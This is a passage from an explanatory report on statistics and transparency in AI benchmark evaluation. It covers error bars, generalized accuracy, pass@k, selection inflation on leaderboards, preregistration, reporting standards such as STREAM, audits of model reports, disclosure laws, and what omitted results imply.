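Repeated attempts at the same item also form a group. Five runs of the coding example produce 2,500 results, and an evaluator who treated them as 2,500 separate items would report a standard error of 1.0 point. For the model that always solves the same 300 tasks, the correct standard error is still 2.2 points. The evaluator can avoid the mistake by averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

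### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

An error bar should account for the choice of questions only if the claim extends beyond the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A model that always solves the same 300 of 500 tasks has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60%, with no error, but a generalized accuracy of 60% give or take about 4 points. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on new questions.

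Leaderboards can mislead when readers take error bars for benchmark accuracy to cover generalized accuracy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the published intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but all 16 pairs overlapped once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold.

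NIST uses a *generalized linear mixed model* to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely. This statistical method estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider population. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals ability minus difficulty. A language model with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the population of difficulties.

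NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were similar to the simple averages, and the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which the evaluator has to check. The method also gives useful estimates of question difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, which may mean that some labels are wrong or that different questions are hard for people and models.

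The grader is a separate source of error. When Messing had three language models grade answers on a safety benchmark, differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Adding items doesn't reduce this error, because it only narrows the interval around the score from one grader. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, in which people grade a sample of the answers, and the evaluator uses their grades to estimate the automatic grader's bias and correct the full result.

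### Combining several attempts

An evaluator with several attempts at each item has to choose how to combine them, and each method measures something different. The table applies five methods to two true/false questions. The model has a 30% chance of answering the first correctly on any attempt and a 70% chance on the second.

| Method | What it measures | 30% question | 70% question |
|---|---|---|---|
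| Mean accuracy | How often a single attempt succeeds | 30% | 70% |
| Pass@5 | Whether at least one of five attempts succeeds | 83% | 99.8% |
| Pass^5 | Whether all five attempts succeed | 0.2% | 17% |
| Majority vote of five | Whether the most common answer is correct | 16% | 84% |
| Best-of-5 | Whether the attempt that a selector picks is correct | 30% with a random selector, 83% with a perfect one | 70% to 99.8% |

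Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running reliable tests, or an evaluator asking whether a model can ever do something dangerous. Pass^k suits a service that has to work every time. Majority voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the others. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Best-of-n also tests the method used to select the answer, so a report should describe that method.

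The choice of metric can change the headline result considerably. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. They calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from ten runs per task. If c of m runs succeed, the task's contribution to pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task solved in 3 of 10 runs adds 0.92 to the pass@5 total before averaging. Fewer runs may be enough, since *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to five trials per task and reports estimates that closely follow results from 80 trials.

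### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model that are all equally good, and each score has an independent chance error of 3 points. Any one score, chosen in advance, would be right on average. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be about 4.6 points too high on average, because it is the one with the most favorable chance error. In Messing's general formula, the expected inflation is the size of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of variants. That maximum is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27, so the inflation would be 1.7, 4.6 and 6.0 points. Scores are inflated in the same way when an evaluator keeps the best result from ten prompts or from ten runs of one configuration.

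Real variants are usually similar models answering the same items, so their errors are partly correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 4.6 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are.

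Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how correlated those variants were. Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of correlation, how many hidden variants the developer could have tested before a published lead would stop being significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they checked 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. Hidden selection matters for the other three. For instance, the third-ranked model's lead is no longer significant if the developer tried three or more variants.

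### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested many variants privately and could withhold the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

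"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested what a developer could gain from repeated submissions to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

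LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. It objected that a simulation in the paper, which showed gains of about 100 points, used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.) LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

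Messing's later analysis mostly supports the operators on the size of the effect. With a median of 163 votes per model, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points. With 3,464 votes, the median for a model at its launch on the live leaderboard, it would add about 10. The operators' reply that the intervals overlap is weaker. The overlap shows that the 17-point gap could be chance, but a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing only the better score.

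LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable when the variants really differ, and fresh votes will then confirm the winner's lead. But those votes can't show whether the winner is better at anything other than pleasing Arena's voters. A fixed benchmark has no fresh votes to correct a lucky score, so the score stays inflated until someone tests the model on new items.

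LMArena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted it to go further by permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### Separate data and a record of what was discarded

An evaluator can remove the inflation by choosing a configuration on one set of items and reporting its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three sets with no items in common: an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the model behaves, a tuning set to compare prompts and settings, and an evaluation set for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. If they run all ten variants on it and report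 the best, the inflation returns. Related items, such as questions about the same passage, should also stay in the same set, or the evaluator will be tuning on items similar to those in the evaluation set.

As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests putting 70–80% of items in the tuning set and 20–30% in the evaluation set, but it says a large collection doesn't need such a large share for tuning. Splitting the items this way increases the standard error of the final result. If the coding example's evaluator kept only 125 of the 500 tasks for that result, the standard error would double to 4.4 points. The evaluator avoided this by tuning on 60 other bug reports.

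The Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. A useful disclosure might read: "We tried ten prompts on 60 tuning tasks, where they scored between 48% and 61%, and ran only the best one on the 500 evaluation tasks." If the evaluator had no separate tuning data, readers can still use the number of attempts to estimate how much picking the best one might have inflated the score. Item-by-item scores for the discarded variants would improve that estimate by showing how correlated the variants' results are.

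### Preregistration

A record written after an evaluation depends on the evaluator's memory and honesty. With *preregistration*, evaluators commit to a plan before they collect results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator files the plan in a repository that date-stamps it. The repository can be public, or open only to a regulator or reviewer. At the end of the last phase, the evaluator files the final report and explains every departure from the plan.

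For the coding example, the plan would name the model, the 500 tasks, the number of attempts and the main metric. It would also state how the evaluator will treat tasks that crash, since deciding this after seeing the results can easily raise the score by a point or two. A date stamp alone doesn't stop someone from running the test first and registering the plan later. Carro and colleagues suggest having outside reviewers comment on the plan, because even small changes they require would expose a test that had already been run.

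The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from medicine and the social sciences. Carro and colleagues illustrate a preregistration protocol with six cases, but five apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the cases don't show whether the protocol would make AI evaluations more accurate.

Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators can preregister a plan and still explore. The plan lets readers see which decisions came before the results and which came after, and evaluators may depart from it if they explain why. This is their reply to the common objection that preregistration doesn't suit elicitation. Nobody can know in advance which prompt will bring out a model's best performance, and an evaluator who stuck to a poor first prompt would underestimate the model. They concede that the protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory analyses and for work on very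 short timelines.

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by registering the search procedure instead of the final configuration. The plan can fix the tuning items, the number of configurations or the computing budget, and the rule for picking a winner, while leaving the prompts open. The evaluator then freezes the winning configuration and runs it once on the evaluation set. Some exploratory findings don't need a registered plan or a separate final run. If an evaluator tries 200 prompts and verifies that one of them got a model to complete a dangerous task, that is enough to show the model can do it. But to claim that the prompt works 40% of the time, the evaluator needs new attempts on items that weren't used to find it.

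## Reporting standards and how to score a report against them

Evaluators who have kept a manifest, calculated an error bar and listed the discarded variants have more material than most readers want. Reporting standards help them choose what to publish. Outsiders can also use the standards to grade a finished report by marking which of the listed items the evaluator disclosed.

### Choosing a standard

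STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed option for tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) designed it for *model reports*, the documents that developers publish alongside new models (also called system cards or model cards). They revised their drafts after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological misuse. They expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity, but warn that it isn't sufficient for *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task.

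Evaluators who are still planning a test will get more from government guidance. NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, came out as an initial public draft in January 2026, so a report that follows it should name the version. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers similar topics. Both deal with the whole process, from setting a goal to analysing the results, but neither provides a way to grade a finished report.

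Readers can compare many models with Evaluation Cards, which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation Cards* as a reporting layer on top of existing databases. Its scores come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public collection of results. Converters translate the output of several common harnesses into this format, so evaluators who use those harnesses don't have to fill in a form. Evaluation Cards then specifies what each score measures and who published it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem subset, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

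*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name. Each card is a short summary of one model's results, with the languages tested and the metric and prompting method for each benchmark. This format exposes gaps in the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, which lists 11 capability benchmarks, has "N.A." in place of the metric for six of them, and contains no safety results. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims and to name the team that has to answer.

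Two proposals cover narrower needs. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) provide a manifest for agent runs that the harness can write automatically. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose best practices for evaluations graded by a language model. They argue that better prompts and bias corrections can't make up for a lack of standard, transparent procedures.

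| Standard | Who applies it | What it describes | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The developer, or an outsider grading the developer | Each dangerous-capability benchmark in a model report | A grade on each criterion |
| NIST AI 800-2 and the International Network's guide | The evaluator, before and during the test | The whole evaluation process | Recommended practices, no grade |
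| Evaluation Cards with Every Eval Ever | Mostly software | Each published score | Warnings about missing settings and conflicting scores |
| EvalCards | The developer | One model across many benchmarks | A short summary |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest | The harness | One agent run | A file of settings, costs and failure counts |

These standards overlap less than their names suggest, and an evaluator can combine them. The evaluator in the coding example could plan the test with the International Network's guide, export the results in the Every Eval Ever format, and write the report using STREAM's criteria on test construction, elicitation and performance. Those criteria make sense for almost any benchmark.

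### How STREAM grading works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the report has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question; the scores that would show the capability is present or absent; a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items; how the evaluator made and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
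| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluator obtained them, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; evidence that would have changed them; expected near-term improvement; time for review before release; disagreements among staff |

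The 28 never all apply to the same evaluation, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and three only if a model does. Another three apply if the evaluator has human scores for comparison, and two if it doesn't. So 23 apply to an evaluation with one kind of grader and human scores for comparison.

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of extra details. A report scores 0 if it misses any part of the minimum, 0.5 if it meets all of it, and 1 if it also gives all or most of the extra details. The assessor grades each benchmark separately on the first five categories and the report as a whole on the sixth.

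The coding example can show how the grades work, although it isn't a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose its report reads: "The model fixed 300 of 500 bugs in a single run (60%, 95% confidence interval 56–64%). The host's content filter was on, and we did not try to bypass it." The item count gets 1 point because the evaluator gave the number and used the whole set. The uncertainty criterion also gets 1 because the report gives an interval, its confidence level, and the number of runs. The safeguards criterion gets 0.5. For full credit, the evaluator would have to explain why nobody tried to bypass the filter and disclose the 40 tasks that the model refused, since refusals affected the result. The report gets 0 on both criteria for evaluations without a human baseline. The first would rise to 0.5 if the report explained in a sentence that paying programmers to fix 500 bugs would cost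 too much, and to 1 if it also gave a rough estimate of the cost.

STREAM counts only what is in the model report. If the benchmark's original paper gives human scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the report gets no credit for a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule so that readers would find the evidence in one place. A report may therefore score zero for leaving out information that is already public, so an assessor should note when that information is available elsewhere.

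McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They include the half-point only to give credit for partial openness. They also concede a weakness in the criteria that apply only in certain cases. For example, a report must mention a test's major limitations if there are any, but an outsider who doesn't know about a limitation can't mark the report down for leaving it out.

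### Grading the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades show what developers disclosed without it.

Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one benchmark's write-up, and another 8 were at best partly met. Each individual write-up met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

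The three developers also left out different things when reporting results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could therefore have improved its report by copying what another developer did, with no new research.

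Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

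OpenAI's report shows the effect of the answer format. OpenAI ran the virology test as ordinary multiple choice, with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where a model has to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after its report, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference. OpenAI did clearly explain a format change for ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

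None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three gaps:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of making them. From that description, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information about prompts and tools, but not enough for an outsider to judge whether a better setup would have raised the score.
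- **Evidence that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. It did not state which combination of results would have led it to assign a higher level of risk.

The grading procedure was careful for such a small study. Two analysts graded most of the benchmarks independently, though only one did the first round for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors settled disagreements in meetings, and they sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what its criteria were meant to capture but weren't neutral about whether they were the right criteria.

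The sample limits the conclusions more than the procedure does. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to grade. The grades therefore don't represent the average developer in 2025, and readers can't use them to rank the same companies now that each has released newer models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and called on others to grade later releases.

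### What large audits measure

Grading by hand is too slow for the thousands of scores on leaderboards and company websites. Reuel and colleagues automatically checked about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their reproducibility check is far less demanding than STREAM. It requires only the temperature and maximum output length, plus the evaluation plan and limits for agent tests. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required field. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

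Those figures describe a database, which may lack settings that evaluators have made public. Reuel and colleagues count a field as missing whether the evaluator withheld it or the database failed to capture it. For example, a temperature reported in a PDF appendix may never reach a database built from leaderboards, converted harness files and volunteers' contributions. The result for agent tests looks especially like a gap in collection, because the plan and limits were missing from every entry. Some evaluators publish such limits, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified.

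The audit also compared developers with outsiders on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. The developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic fields and the outsiders' entries 16.6%. Because the pairs were the same, the gap can't be due to developers reporting on different tests. It could still be due to how the results reached the database, since outsiders may be more likely to submit harness files that already contain the settings, while developers tend to announce scores in documents and blog posts. The finding supports the claim that developers' settings are harder to get in a usable form. Someone would have to read the 180 original reports to show that developers never disclosed them.

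A similar problem affects the audit's figure for benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, or 3 of 28 fields. But the database held a documentation card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and those without scored 11%. Because most benchmarks have no card, the median falls among them and mainly reflects how many cards the project had generated. A benchmark with a thorough published paper but no card would get the same low score.

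A benchmark can also be well documented when its runs are not. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 documentation fields, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported on it lack the temperature or the output limit.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs, about 900, had results from more than one party. They could compare 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. On MATH-500, GPT-5's score ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on the source.

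Some of these conflicts are probably not real. The 5% threshold is the same for every test and ignores chance variation, so on a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it. Errors in matching names can also create false conflicts. The audit lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can confuse benchmarks whose names are ambiguous. The 51.9% is best read as the share of cases that need an explanation.

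Moghadasi and Ghaderi took the opposite approach and read a small number of papers closely. They had found two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon with both they could not decide which to cite. The two evaluators had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. To see how common this was, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions. Each paper could get 0, 0.5 or 1 for five kinds of information: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. (The harness score didn't apply to the older benchmarks.)

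The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models in a form that earned credit, and none identified the exact software environment by its digest. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, largely because it sorted its agents' failures into five named types and counted them. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20.

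The extra harness score raises the agent papers' average by Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, contrary to what they suggest. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, and dropping that score would lower their overall average to 0.36. The gap between the agent papers and the older papers comes from the other fields, and some of it depends on how the auditor treated cost. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training compute, but it got 0 because it doesn't give the cost of the evaluation itself. Applying the stricter rule to MBPP would lower the older papers' average from 0.66 to 0.59.

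One person scored everything in a single pass, which makes inconsistencies like that hard to avoid. For two of the agent benchmarks, the full text failed to load, so the auditor relied on the paper's abstract and the code repository's introduction. The study is a pilot, and its averages describe 12 papers that introduced benchmarks, not the many later reports that use them. Its scoring rules are more useful than its averages because they settle cases that any auditor will face. For example, "greedy decoding" (temperature zero) doesn't count as a full description of the settings unless the paper also gives the number of attempts per task.

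### What a report may leave out

Some details would be harmful to publish. A complete sample question about modifying a virus might help someone do it, and a description of how the evaluator got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing a test's questions also risks contaminating future models' training data. Developers may also withhold details for commercial reasons, since a good elicitation method can be valuable to competitors.

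STREAM accepts these reasons for withholding a sensitive detail, but the report must say that an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has received the detail. The report must also include a statement from that body, called an *attestation*. With a suitable attestation, the developer gets the same credit as if it had published the detail.

In practice this creates three tiers of disclosure. The first is public and covers most of what the standards require, such as the number of items, the confidence interval and the model version, which are rarely dangerous to reveal. The second is redacted text. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator blacks out the name of the pathogen, the genetic target and the steps of the procedure. The reader still learns that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol, that the hidden steps run to about 600 words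 and that the question is of roughly average difficulty. The third tier is material that would reveal too much even if redacted, and it goes only to the independent body.

Evaluators can treat private test items the same way. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one sample question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test, and still shows readers what kind of task it is. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the full set. Anyone who later gets the questions can then confirm that they are the ones used for the reported score.

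An attestation is more useful when its wording is specific. "We shared our methods with an outside institute" leaves out what the institute examined and concluded. A better statement would name the institute, list the files it examined, and give its own conclusion, for instance that the prompts and tools met the standard of current practice. It should also mention who paid for the review and how long the reviewers had. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they would know which claims depend on that trust.

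### What the law requires

Legal duties to report evaluations are recent and mainly cover severe risks. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow it give the EU's AI Office a model report with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would fill one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, but only for the regulator, since the public may see just a summary.

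California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require enough detail for anyone to repeat a test, so a summary could comply without including any prompts or item counts.

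New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish the settings behind an ordinary coding or mathematics score, so reporting standards remain voluntary for most of the numbers in a launch announcement.

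### Do checklists encourage box-ticking?

Critics of checklists expect evaluators to write only the minimum needed to satisfy each item. For example, an evaluator could answer "Does the report describe how the test was developed?" with one uninformative sentence. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with ones that require specific information even in a brief answer, such as whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

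There is some evidence that checklists help. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2025) assessed more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024 against criteria for good research, such as statistical tests and reproducibility, and considers conference checklists effective. In the twelve-paper audit, which also bears on the objection, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements about how an evaluation was run and gave zeros only for omissions. If most gaps come from evaluators not thinking to include a detail, a list that reminds them should work. But the audited papers were written without such a list, so the audit can't show how people behave once a grade depends on their answers.

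Automation removes much of the temptation to fill in a form carelessly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines for two open-source agent programs, which now save settings such as temperature at the end of each run, so reporting them takes almost no effort. Their program for checking the saved files detects missing fields and wrong data types, but would accept a temperature of 999. Software also can't supply the parts of a report that need judgement, such as why a test is relevant to a threat or what result would have changed the developer's mind. All three model reports lacked these items or covered them poorly.

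The more serious risk is that readers will assume that a high disclosure score means the evaluation was good. Reuel and colleagues call this *safetywashing* when a developer encourages it. They avoid letter grades and pass marks for that reason, but admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading. Readers can misread STREAM grades in the same way. Anyone who publishes grades can make them harder to misuse by printing the evidence beside each one, as Reed and colleagues did in files released with their paper, so that readers can look up the sentence behind any grade they doubt.

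## When a missing result counts as evidence of a problem

STREAM scores a missing result as zero whether the evaluator forgot to report it, never measured it, or left it out because it was unfavorable. Readers want to distinguish these cases when deciding how far to trust a score. Some omissions are strong evidence that something went wrong, but many are almost no evidence of a problem. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how often evaluators with sound results omit the same information.

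### The likelihood ratio

A *hidden failure* here means a fault that the missing result would have exposed, such as an automatic grader that often disagrees with human graders. Before noticing the gap, the reader has some estimate of how likely such a fault is, called the *prior*. The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The gap changes the odds as follows:

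Odds after the omission = prior odds × P(omitted given failure) ÷ P(omitted given no failure)

The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, failing and sound reports omit the result equally often, so the omission doesn't help distinguish them. The table shows two cases that start from a 20% prior and use illustrative, not measured, omission rates.

| | Field that most reports omit | Field that most sound reports include |
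|---|---|---|
| Failing reports that omit it | 99% | 80% |
| Sound reports that omit it | 94% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.05 | 8 |
| Odds after the omission | 0.26 | 2 |
| Probability of a hidden failure | 21% | 67% |

Suppose 20 of 100 reports have a fault. If 95 reports omit a field and about 20 of those have the fault, the share is about 21%, hardly higher than the 20% among all reports. If only 24 reports omit the field and 16 of those have the fault, the share is about 67%. The temperature setting is probably closer to the first case, since about 94% of the entries that Reuel and colleagues checked lacked it.

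The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 8, a reader who initially put the probability of a problem at 5% ends at 30%, and one who started at 50% ends at 89%. Readers who agree on how strongly an omission suggests a problem can therefore still disagree about whether the report has one.

Readers also have to be careful when combining omissions as evidence. Two gaps with a likelihood ratio of 8 each would raise a 20% prior to 94%, but only if evaluators leave them for unrelated reasons. A half-page launch announcement leaves out nearly everything because it is short, so the tenth missing field adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

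### Why silence might mean bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that implies a very high likelihood ratio. It concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. Sellers may stay silent but can't lie, and buyers know this.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose five of them have measured how often their automatic graders agree with people, and the results are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. If none of them published, readers would assume the average, 85%, for each. The evaluators with 95% and 90% therefore gain by publishing, and do so. Readers then know that the other three have 85%, 80% or 75%, and lower their estimate to 80%. Now the evaluator with 85% gains by publishing. That leaves two, with an average of 77.5%, so the one with 80% publishes as well. Only the evaluator with 75% stays silent,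 and readers can infer from this that its result is the lowest.

This argument fails when any of several assumptions is false. If it held in practice, nobody would need reporting standards, because every evaluator except those with the worst results would report theirs voluntarily, and readers could assume that any missing result was the worst possible.

One assumption is that every sender has the information. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden when readers can't tell a sender who is withholding a result from one who never had it. Suppose another five evaluators never checked their graders, which are just as good on average. The evaluators with 80% and 75% can now stay silent too, and readers can't tell them from the five who never checked. The average agreement for the seven silent evaluators' graders is about 83%, so an evaluator with 80%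 looks better by saying nothing. Only two of the seven, or 29%, are withholding a result, so readers who assumed the worst about all seven would be wrong about most of them.

Publishing may also require a legal review or reveal a method that competitors could copy. If these drawbacks are as bad for each of the original five evaluators as losing six points in readers' estimates, the evaluators with 95% and 90% still publish. The one with 85% would gain only five points over the silent group's average of 80%, so it stays silent along with the two below it, and the missing results then include an ordinary one as well as bad ones.

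The argument also depends on readers being sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions accurately. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld.

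Readers of AI evaluations seldom get such feedback, because the withheld number rarely comes out later. If readers kept assuming 85% for every silent evaluator, those with 80% and 75% could both stay silent without losing anything, and readers would overestimate them by 7.5 points on average. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". But if some evaluators never ran the check, or publishing is expensive, readers should be less suspicious than the 1981 argument implies. The experiment suggests that many people are too trusting even when neither is the case.

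### Unreported outcomes in medical trials

Medicine has some of the best evidence about omissions, because researchers often file a protocol that lists the outcomes they plan to measure. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 journal articles that followed. Danish ethics committees had reviewed the trials in 1994 and 1995. The researchers counted an outcome as incompletely reported if the articles gave too little data to combine it with results from other trials.

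In the median trial, half of the outcomes about a treatment's benefits and 65% of those about its harms were incompletely reported. Statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported than non-significant ones, 2.4 times as high for benefits and 4.7 times as high for harms. In 62% of the trials that named a primary outcome, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one between the protocol and the articles.

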